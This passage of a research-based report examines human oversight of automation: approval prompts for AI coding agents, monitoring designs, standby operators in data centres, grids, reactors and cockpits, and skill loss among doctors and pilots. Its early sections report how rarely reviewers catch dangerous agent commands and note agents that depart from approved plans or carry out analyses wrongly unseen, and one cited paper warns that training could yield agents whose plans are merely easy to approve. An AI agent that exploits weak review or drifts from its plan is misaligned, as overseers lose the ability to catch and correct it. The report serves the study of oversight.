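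Anthropic's experiment lets us redo the calculation with rough figures for real people. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, one of them dangerous, and the user catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about all 200 actions, the user has an 8% chance of catching the dangerous one. If the agent asks only about the 50 actions that a guard rates riskiest, and these include the dangerous one 90% of the time, the chance is about 15%. Asking about only 50 actions works better whenever the guard's selection includes the dangerous one more than about 47% of the time. A random selection would include it 25% of the time.

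So Turan's conclusion seems to hold for much weaker reviewers than those in the model. But the approval gate is still inadequate, because a 15% detection rate is poor. Showing a reviewer fewer prompts lets her perform as well as she did when fresh, but fresh reviewers already performed badly in Anthropic's experiment.

### Experienced users interrupt more

People who use Claude Code a lot seem to choose to move away from approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%.

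Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had done around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. In this report's terms, the user moves from in the loop to on the loop. There are also less favorable explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve every step can reject an action when asked to approve it, so they have little need to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

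The reasons for interrupting suggest that these users do pay attention, but mostly to the quality of the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists, so the study doesn't show that watching catches more dangers than approving does.

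The agent also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Like a robotaxi's request for help, this works only when the system detects that it is unsure. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic concludes from this that lawmakers should not require a person to approve every action, because doing so would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment supports the claim, at least when there are hundreds of commands to review.

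### Errors that no prompt shows

Someone who reads a dangerous command can at least see it, but *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes mistakes that would have passed any permission prompt. Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code do ordinary scientific tasks.

In one task the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. The results fell within the accepted range, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the scientists read the record of the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

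The project's lead researcher described another error that can arise when an agent labels the leg movements of a walking fly. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph looks right.

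In either case, the approver would have seen a request to run an analysis script and had no reason to refuse it. Approving the plan might not have helped with the flies either, because the problem was how the agent carried out the task.

Passi and Singh argue that stepping in is useful only if people also know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing and have some control over it. They think developers tend to add a confirmation button because it is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work. The full record often can't replace that account. In one test they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

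They recommend a few well-chosen cues instead. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a scientist can tell at a glance from a simple graph of both whether something has gone badly wrong, though not whether labels are off by one frame. A scientist can also prevent errors by writing the method into the instructions, but gains little from delegating the work if every step has to be spelled out.

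Passi and Singh studied one laboratory and chose telling cases, so their work can't show how common such errors are. The laboratory's scientists also examined the runs afterwards instead of watching them live. The study does show that some serious errors are visible only in the method, not in a list of commands or a correct-looking result.

### Proposals for better approval

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on how to keep reviewers alert, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automated systems wears down the attention and judgement needed to supervise them. It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when they train the next model, they may produce agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve.

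Their proposals change what the approver has to do:

- Under bounded autonomy, an organisation defines in advance what the agent may do without asking, and so saves people's attention for decisions that need judgement.
- In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the user then looks at all of its changes together.
- Action gating stops the agent before a consequential step and may offer several options. The approver then has a choice and not merely a veto, which Chiodo and colleagues would class as an endpoint action.
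- Planted errors reveal whether a reviewer is still paying attention. A missed one can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to schedule breaks, reward careful review over volume and choose reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. A lone developer using Claude Code doesn't meet the last condition, because he is the reviewer and also wants the agent to finish.

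They draw these ideas from research on automation and human attention, and they haven't tested the package on people who supervise agents. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools that make them think harder. The case for planted errors is the strongest so far, because Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect a planted error and revealed a weakness that the approval rate could not. A company could run the same test on its own staff. Batch review comes too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent.

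### Commands, plans or intervention

There is fairly strong evidence against routinely asking people to approve single commands. People in Anthropic's experiment caught few dangers even when fresh, and those in the game did better only when a third of the commands were threats. But an irreversible action can only be stopped beforehand, since a user watching a 45-second turn can't undo a deletion that takes one second.

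Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions agents took through its public API, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If only these needed approval, a person would review roughly one action in 125. The reviewer would stay relatively alert and could reasonably spend several minutes on each request.

Plans are better suited to routine approval, because there are few of them and they state what the agent is trying to achieve. However, the agent may not follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, an assumption that failed in the fruit fly case.

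For work that can be undone, the evidence therefore tentatively favours intervention, with the user judging the agent's actions against an approved plan. Rejected plans and frequent interruptions show that people are engaged, but not that they catch errors. Anthropic planted its danger only in a command prompt. Repeating the experiment with a flaw hidden in a plan, or introduced halfway through a run, would test the alternatives much better.

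## Standby operators in control rooms, data centres and cockpits

A standby operator has less time to decide than someone who approves an AI agent's commands. The agent waits however long the approver takes, but when automation fails, the process keeps running while the operator works out what has happened.

### How much time a takeover needs

Takeovers follow much the same order everywhere. Automation runs the process, a fault appears and an alarm sounds. The operator works out what state the system is in, decides what to do and does it, and the process takes a while to respond. All of this has to fit between the fault and the damage:

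alarm + diagnosis + decision + action + response < time available

Suppose the cooling fans in a data hall stop, and the servers will overheat in 12 minutes unless cooling resumes. The alarm sounds after one minute. The operator needs four minutes to find out that a controller has failed, one to decide to run the fans by hand, and two to reach the panel and start them. The air takes another two minutes to cool, so the servers are safe ten minutes after the fans stopped, with two minutes to spare. If a slow sensor delays the alarm by three minutes, the servers overheat even if she does everything right. These times are assumptions, but they show that it can already be too late to take over when the operator first learns of a fault.

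Other processes give operators only seconds to respond. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gives the example of a pressurised water reactor, a common type of nuclear reactor, which can fail too quickly for anyone to diagnose the fault. She concludes that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

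Automation can also hide a fault until the operator has little time left to respond. If a tank leaks slowly, its controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level on the operator's screen stays normal. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, when the leak may already be serious. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to detect when their own corrections are unusual, and to fail obviously.

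### Why watching is harder than it looks

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. Her five-page paper is mostly about industrial plants and reports no new experiments. Her argument begins with designers who think people are unreliable. They automate every task they can and leave the operator the ones they couldn't work out how to automate, including some of the hardest, such as dealing with faults nobody foresaw.

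Running the plant by hand used to prepare operators for faults. Automation removes that practice, so a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner when she takes over. She also needs more skill than usual at that point, because something is probably wrong with the plant.

A standby operator also lacks current information. Someone who controls a plant by hand knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A standby operator who must act within a minute doesn't have time to do that.

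Until a standby operator has to take over, her job is to watch for events that hardly ever happen, which people do badly. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The last premise is that a company installs automation because it controls the process better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check its decisions. When a computer makes decisions faster than she can and from more variables, she can't verify them. At best, she can tell whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone actively controlling the process can do.

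So a company can't simply put cheaper, untrained staff in front of the screens. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that they wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. But skilled operators may not want the job. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

### Experiments on attention and awareness

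Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported whenever it jumped twice the normal distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

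Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the double jumps after two hours, so "impossible" is too strong. But the double jumps came every few minutes on average, while an operator may wait months for a serious fault and may not know what it will look like.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss of current information in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), focusing on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Participants worked on navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The system only advised some participants but made the decisions for others.

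In a study by Endsley and Kiris, people who had relied on an expert system took longer to decide when it failed than people who had worked without it. Participants' awareness fell most under full automation. They could still report the facts in front of them but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris think this was mainly because people had been receiving information passively instead of working through it.

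This was a short laboratory task, so the size of the delay is a poor guide to the delay to expect in a power station. But the direction of the effect supports Bainbridge and suggests that people take over more easily if they have been making some of the decisions. Google, by contrast, took the routine decisions away from its data centre operators.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy.

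The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence options, picks the best of those that satisfy its safety limits, and sends the instructions to the data centre. A local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. A person who approved every set of instructions would have to make 288 decisions a day.

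By Google's own measurements, the cooling was 12% more efficient at launch than before AI control, and around 30% more efficient after nine months. The 30% is lower than the 40% reported for the recommendations, perhaps because Google deliberately kept the new system within a narrower range of settings. The two figures may also measure different things, so they don't show that the operators did better. The clearest gain was that operators no longer had to carry out the changes, although Gamble and Gao don't say how many hours this saved.

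The operators still set safety limits, supervised the system and could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the ordinary rule-based automation on site. The cooling also switched to a neutral state automatically if the AI broke a safety limit. An operator who distrusted the AI could therefore take over without first diagnosing the problem or having to run the cooling by hand.

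The limits also help people check a machine that does the job better than they do. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed when the AI took advantage of winter weather to produce colder water than usual. Without an explanation, someone might have taken that reading for a fault. With limits in place, an operator only has to know whether the equipment can tolerate water that cold, and can leave efficiency to the AI.

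Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators switched off AI control, or whether they were right to. This information would be the best evidence of what the operators' supervision added.

### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

Eight years later, most of the industry is more cautious than Google was. In its *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Uptime Institute asked operators which decisions they would leave to an AI system adequately trained on past data.

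| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

The answers describe what respondents would allow, which may differ from what their data centres do. They suggest a division of labour in which software helps with alarms and diagnosis while people decide and act. The share of respondents who expected AI to lower the risk of human error fell from 51% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. In July, Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warned that the tools may also erode staff skills.

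Advice to managers divides the work in a similar way. TechTarget's *AI operating models* suggests that engineers should approve the shutdown of a server rack, that AI can move work between computers while operators watch, and that cooling can run without human input. Michael Gale of the data company EnterpriseDB said in IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* (2026) that people will increasingly be left with unusual events and crises. He meant this as a sensible use of staff, but Bainbridge worried about this same division of labour.

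More standby operators may be off site when a crisis occurs. Remote jobs made up 11% of postings for data-centre technicians and engineers in 2025, up from 6% in 2024, according to figures from the labour-market firm Lightcast cited by IT Brew. A remote operator can change a setting as quickly as one on site, but if a valve is stuck, the response time has to include finding someone who can reach it.

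The newest data centres leave operators less time to step in. Computers for AI produce so much heat that many need liquid cooling, and their power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for cooling, says a conventional controller responds three to five minutes late because it reacts only once the coolant has warmed up. Phaidra's agent instead monitors the computers' power use and adjusts the cooling equipment directly. The company claims a response delay of under ten seconds and temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller than with a well-tuned conventional controller. The agent replaced a conventional controller rather than an operator, since no operator could have adjusted the coolant every few seconds.

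When coolant leaks, someone may have to stop the affected computers, cut their power and close valves, but different teams usually look after the computers and the building. NVIDIA (2026), which makes the computers, sells software that coordinates the response. Staff make the urgent decisions in advance, when they have time to think, by choosing a policy based on where a leak is and how many devices it affects. The policy can cover only the kinds of leak they imagined. When a sensor detects water, the software follows the policy, and people investigate afterwards.

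### Electricity grids

Power grids already rely on automation for faults that need the fastest response. If a tree falls on a power line, protective relays usually disconnect the line in a fraction of a second, before a person could react. Operators deal with the after-effects, such as other lines that now carry too much current.

AI in the control room mostly helps operators understand the situation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes systems that give operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an AI tool that helps make sense of alarms. Grid software also has to handle operators' vocabulary. According to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a general chatbot asked which outages affect "COI" might interpret the term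 as a certificate of insurance instead of the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link. OATI sells such software and says its design keeps a human in the loop.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes agents that run grid calculations on request, and one, Grid-Agent, that works on correcting voltage problems and overloads. Even so, a common design it describes is an assistant for the operator, who needs to see the assumptions behind each recommendation. Grid operators have good reason to keep the final decision, because a wrong switching action can cut off whole towns. But advice shortens a takeover only if the operator can judge it faster than she could work out the answer herself. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

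### How many people a reactor needs

A data-centre company can choose how many people it keeps on shift, but regulators set a minimum for nuclear plants. In the United States, a site with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on every shift. A licensed operator must be at the controls at all times.

Newer designs have started to change these numbers. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a staffing plan by NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, that allows three licensed operators to run up to twelve reactors from one control room. NuScale argues that the operators have few urgent tasks because each reactor can shut down and cool itself without power or human action. Older reactors also shut down automatically, but they depend more on pumps and valves to remove the heat that the fuel continues to produce.

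The smaller crew therefore depends on the reactor giving operators more time to respond, so they don't need to work faster. As with robotaxis, the staffing ratio is most reassuring when problems arise separately. An earthquake could set off alarms at twelve reactors at once, with three people to handle them. Automatic cooling is meant to keep the reactors safe in the meantime, but the crew would still have to decide which to deal with first. No power station of this design is running yet, so the evidence comes from simulators and engineering analysis.

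### One pilot at the controls during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots on long flights. European rules currently require two pilots on commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether the change could be as safe as normal two-pilot operation. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that this can't currently be demonstrated.

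The proposal would create a second standby role, with the sleeping pilot ready to take over from the pilot at the controls, who is already on standby for the autopilot. Pilots may already take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposal would leave one pilot alone for two hours or more.

Waking the other pilot takes seconds, but a newly woken pilot may not be much use, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes according to earlier research. In the simulator trials, the procedure barred a woken pilot from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants in one set of trials found this rule hard to follow in an emergency, and several thought a fixed waiting time unrealistic. It seemed especially odd for a captain to wait while a colleague dealt with a failure.

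The trials didn't find that sleep inertia made crews perform worse. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot at the controls. But there were few participants, and the second pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire started, having woken less than three minutes earlier. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a fire that begins while he is asleep.

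The lone pilot may also fall ill and be unable to wake the sleeping pilot. In a simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, a colleague in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. A colleague can see that the pilot is sweating or has entered something illogical, and can ask whether she is all right. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as accurate as a colleague, particularly when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for illogical inputs doesn't help much during a long cruise, when the pilot may have no inputs to make. Cabin crew could check on the pilot occasionally, but they might come too late.

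A lone pilot also has nobody to check her decisions. In one trial, the pilot chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed it together. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces this cross-check.

A simpler problem is that the pilot has to stay in her seat. Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, and some medical conditions make the need more frequent or urgent. If she has to leave while her colleague is still groggy, the study would count her as incapacitated.

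This evidence doesn't prove that the arrangement would cause more accidents. The researchers couldn't judge how well some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot work, because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. Still, it is reasonable to expect those who want to remove a safeguard to show that something else does its job. The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further and doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level. But its members have jobs at stake, and the study supports only the narrower claim about current cockpits.

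AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the conclusion was expected, because the agency had already said that cockpits would have to change first. EASA now wants to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. The agency would consider single-pilot flights only after the system had proved its benefit with two pilots on board. Rutten and colleagues also expect no savings from reducing the crew unless regulators change the limits on pilots' working hours.

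### Designs that give people more time

The usual reply to Bainbridge is that engineers can make sudden takeovers rarer. She proposed several ways to do this herself, but they are more available in some settings than in others.

Better displays shorten the diagnosis, and almost any process with sensors can have them. For aircraft, Rutten and colleagues recommend a summary of how the flight developed while the second pilot slept. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes a grid tool called DrAgent, which sets out its analysis of a fault step by step so that operators can inspect it. But a display may fail in the same emergency, so Bainbridge thought it sensible to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and use software for the details.

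A plant can fail more slowly if it stores heat, water or energy. A reactor that sits in a large pool of water gives its crew more time to respond than one that depends on pumps. In data centres, making cooling more efficient can reduce that time. Phaidra says operators have kept their buildings colder than necessary as a buffer against sudden heat, and that its agent makes this wasteful practice unnecessary. But removing the buffer also leaves people less time to respond if the cooling fails or the agent stops working.

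The computers also slow down when they get too hot, which protects them. This is an automatic safe state, a condition the system can reach by itself and in which it does little harm. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Google's cooling could return to its older rules. A reactor can stop its chain reaction, though the remaining heat must still be removed. A grid can disconnect one line, but switching everything off would not protect its customers.

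An aircraft in cruise can't stop. The nearest equivalent is an autopilot that keeps it flying safely until the resting pilot is ready, which Rutten and colleagues consider necessary if the lone pilot is incapacitated. If sleep inertia lasts as long as the earlier research suggests, the autopilot might have to do this for more than half an hour. An engine failure leaves less time to wait, because the aircraft will almost always have to descend. The pilot who is awake has to deal with it alone until her colleague is fully alert.

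## How the skill to take over is lost and kept

Extra time helps only if the person taking over still knows what to do. An autopilot can keep an aircraft steady while the second pilot wakes up, but she may have lost skills she hasn't used for years.

### Skill as a stock

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat an organisation's skill as a stock that shrinks unless it is replenished. Next period's capacity is what remains of today's capacity, plus any practice and training that have started to take effect. Forgetting and resignations reduce the stock, and experienced hires add to it.

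They model a skill called verification capacity, the ability of an organisation's people to detect a given kind of error without the automated checker. It has to be defined separately for each kind of error, because a software team may be good at spotting crashes and bad at spotting security holes. It also has to be defined for unaided work, because a radiologist who finds nearly every tumour with software that marks suspicious areas may find far fewer without it, and the hospital can't work out how many from her results with the software.

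A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, found that people lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. This is a problem for standby operators because their hardest task is usually diagnosis, which is a cognitive skill.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

The closest thing to a direct measurement of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28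 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After adjustment for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

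Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that the journal later published a correction restoring an omitted variable, the reason for the colonoscopy, and that critics pointed to a near-doubling in the number of procedures. Rushed doctors may find less even if they have lost no skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

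Even if AI caused the drop in detection, a change in how the doctors searched seems a more plausible explanation than lost skill. For lost skill to explain it, doctors with decades of practice would have had to lose a fifth of their detection rate within months, while still doing about 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. In an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes moved over less of the image when they used detection software. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marker may search less thoroughly without it, and she would need to change a habit instead of relearning a skill.

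A newer trial in Norway tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
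|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance differed significantly before and after AI. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The trial is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish study less directly than it seems to. The Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without AI, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may be most of what the Polish doctors missed, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per colonoscopy hardly changed. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, a fall of about five percentage points is still within the margin of error.

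A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over three years. Doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials, found that trainees detect more while they have the software. Neither study settles how trainees would perform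 without the software, which the review calls the priority question for research.

### Airline pilots

Airlines have automated routine flying for much longer. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. So a pilot may still hold the aircraft level but struggle to keep track of where it is and what to do next.

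Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This fits the idea that the skill needs regular practice, since thousands of old flying hours seem to help less than a few recent ones. But the researchers didn't assign the practice, and pilots who are good at manual flying may choose to do more of it.

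The pilot studies and the Polish study both suggest that less practice weakens skill, but they don't show every step in between. Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could show those steps. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, record how much each team still practises, and periodically test everyone without the tool.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

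Organisations may let skill decline even if they foresee the consequences. In Gan and Gan's model, people and an automated checker each contribute evidence about whether an error is present. More evidence improves detection, but usually by less and less. A skilled person can therefore add much more to a weak checker than to an excellent one, which leaves few errors for her to catch.

Their formula can quantify this. For staff with little training and a 5% false alarm rate, one extra unit of skill raises detection by about 10 percentage points with the weakest checker in their example, and by 0.2 points with the strongest. If the strongest checker fails, the same unit adds about 16 points, but the organisation has to pay for it all the time.

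The table gives their results for three organisations after a long period in which the checker worked. The periods have no fixed length.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

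These results come from a model, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the costs and the rate at which skill fades, and they assume that people's evidence is independent of the checker's. If staff need expertise to interpret a tool's output, a better tool could make skill more valuable.

The organisation with the best checker counts the full harm of every missed error, and over a long history it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. Its weakness is at the start of a breakdown. A company that checks invoices might reasonably accept this because it can recheck them later, but a chemical plant may have an accident in the first period of the breakdown.

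Gan and Gan therefore distinguish minimising average harm from guaranteeing a minimum detection rate. In their example, requiring that staff always be able to detect at least half of all errors unaided adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker and nothing to those of the other two, which already meet the requirement. A cheaper emergency measure is for reviewers to accept 20% false alarms instead of 5% while the checker is down. The worst-prepared organisation then detects 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. Somebody has to deal with the extra false alarms, so this works best where people can delay decisions.

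### Why retraining comes too late

A company might plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Suppose it needs a capacity of 1, loses 10% of its capacity each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

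The exponent is three because the first decision comes before any loss. On the day the checker fails, the company therefore needs 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods, the company would need more than twice the skill the task requires.

The rates here are invented, but a manager can substitute her own. If resignations were the only loss, a control room that needs ten qualified operators would have to start with 14. It could start with fewer if trainees were due to qualify during the interval, or if operators stayed in practice by working manually, without the checker.

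### How much work people must keep

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, work out how much of a job has to go through a person to keep her skill constant. Call that share *h*, and let *p* be the machine's failure rate. Their worker loses skill when she leaves work to a machine that functions, so her loss is proportional to *g*(1 − *h*)(1 − *p*), where *g* is the rate of loss. Her learning is proportional to *f* *h* *p*(1 − *p*), where *f* is the rate of learning. The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects their assumption that people learn most from a machine that sometimes works and sometimes fails. Skill stays constant when loss and learning are equal. The factor (1 − *p*) cancels, which leaves

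*h* = *g* / (*f* *p* + *g*).

With *f* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, people must keep 50% of the work if the machine fails 10% of the time, and 91% if it fails 1% of the time. A better machine thus seems to require more human work, because people have fewer failures to learn from.

Bauer applies the formula to real occupations. It gives 75% for software development, with an assumed failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, with 10%. Bauer concludes that a department must have its radiologists read more than nine in ten cases "without decisive machine input" to preserve their skill. These figures are much too precise for the evidence. The rates used in the formula are rough estimates, and the one for skill loss in radiology rests on the Polish colonoscopy study, which concerns another specialty and may not have measured skill loss.

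The bigger problem is the assumption that people learn only when the machine fails. Bauer also considers the case where checking a correct result teaches a fraction *k* of what a failure does. In that case, *p* in the formula becomes *k* + *p*(1 − *k*), which changes the answer a great deal for the same *f* and *g*.

| What a correct case teaches, compared with a failure | Share people must keep if the machine fails 10% of the time | If it fails 1% of the time |
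|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth as much | 34% | 48% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% |
| Just as much | 9% | 9% |

So even a little learning from ordinary cases nearly halves the 91%. If ordinary cases teach half as much, the machine's reliability hardly matters, and Bauer's figure for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. In several other patterns of learning that Singh and colleagues consider, the required share still rises with reliability, but it stays constant if people simply learn from exposure to a working machine.

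Bauer thinks ordinary cases teach very little and cites a study of mammograms (breast X-rays). Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of them correctly, but only 19.8% when the AI had suggested a wrong answer. This is striking evidence that wrong suggestions mislead people, but these figures don't measure what people learn from cases in which the AI is right.

How much practice a person gets from "keeping" a case also depends on how they handle it. Someone who glances at a correct answer and clicks "accept" probably learns little, but a radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the machine's answer gets the same practice whether or not the machine would have been right. The pilot studies also suggest that ordinary work counts as practice, since the recent flying that predicted skill was presumably mostly uneventful. For unaided work, the bottom row of the table therefore seems a better guess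 than the top one, though the 9% depends on invented rates of learning and loss.

The formula gives the amount of practice needed to preserve skill, which may be more than a company wants to pay for. In the model of Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers can't leave gives them less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, because it expects to need them less often. It gives the least skilled workers the most practice, since they are the cheapest to train to a useful standard. If workers can change jobs, practice also helps to attract them, and the firm may give the most practice to the most skilled instead. Competition may also remove the junior jobs where people first learn the work.

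### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require operators to stay in practice. Gan and Gan report that American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep their licences active. That is 56 to 60 hours, or roughly a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can work alone again.

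Most of those hours probably pass without a serious fault, so they do more to keep her familiar with the plant than to prepare her for emergencies. The regulator separately requires operators to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and to pass an annual operating test.

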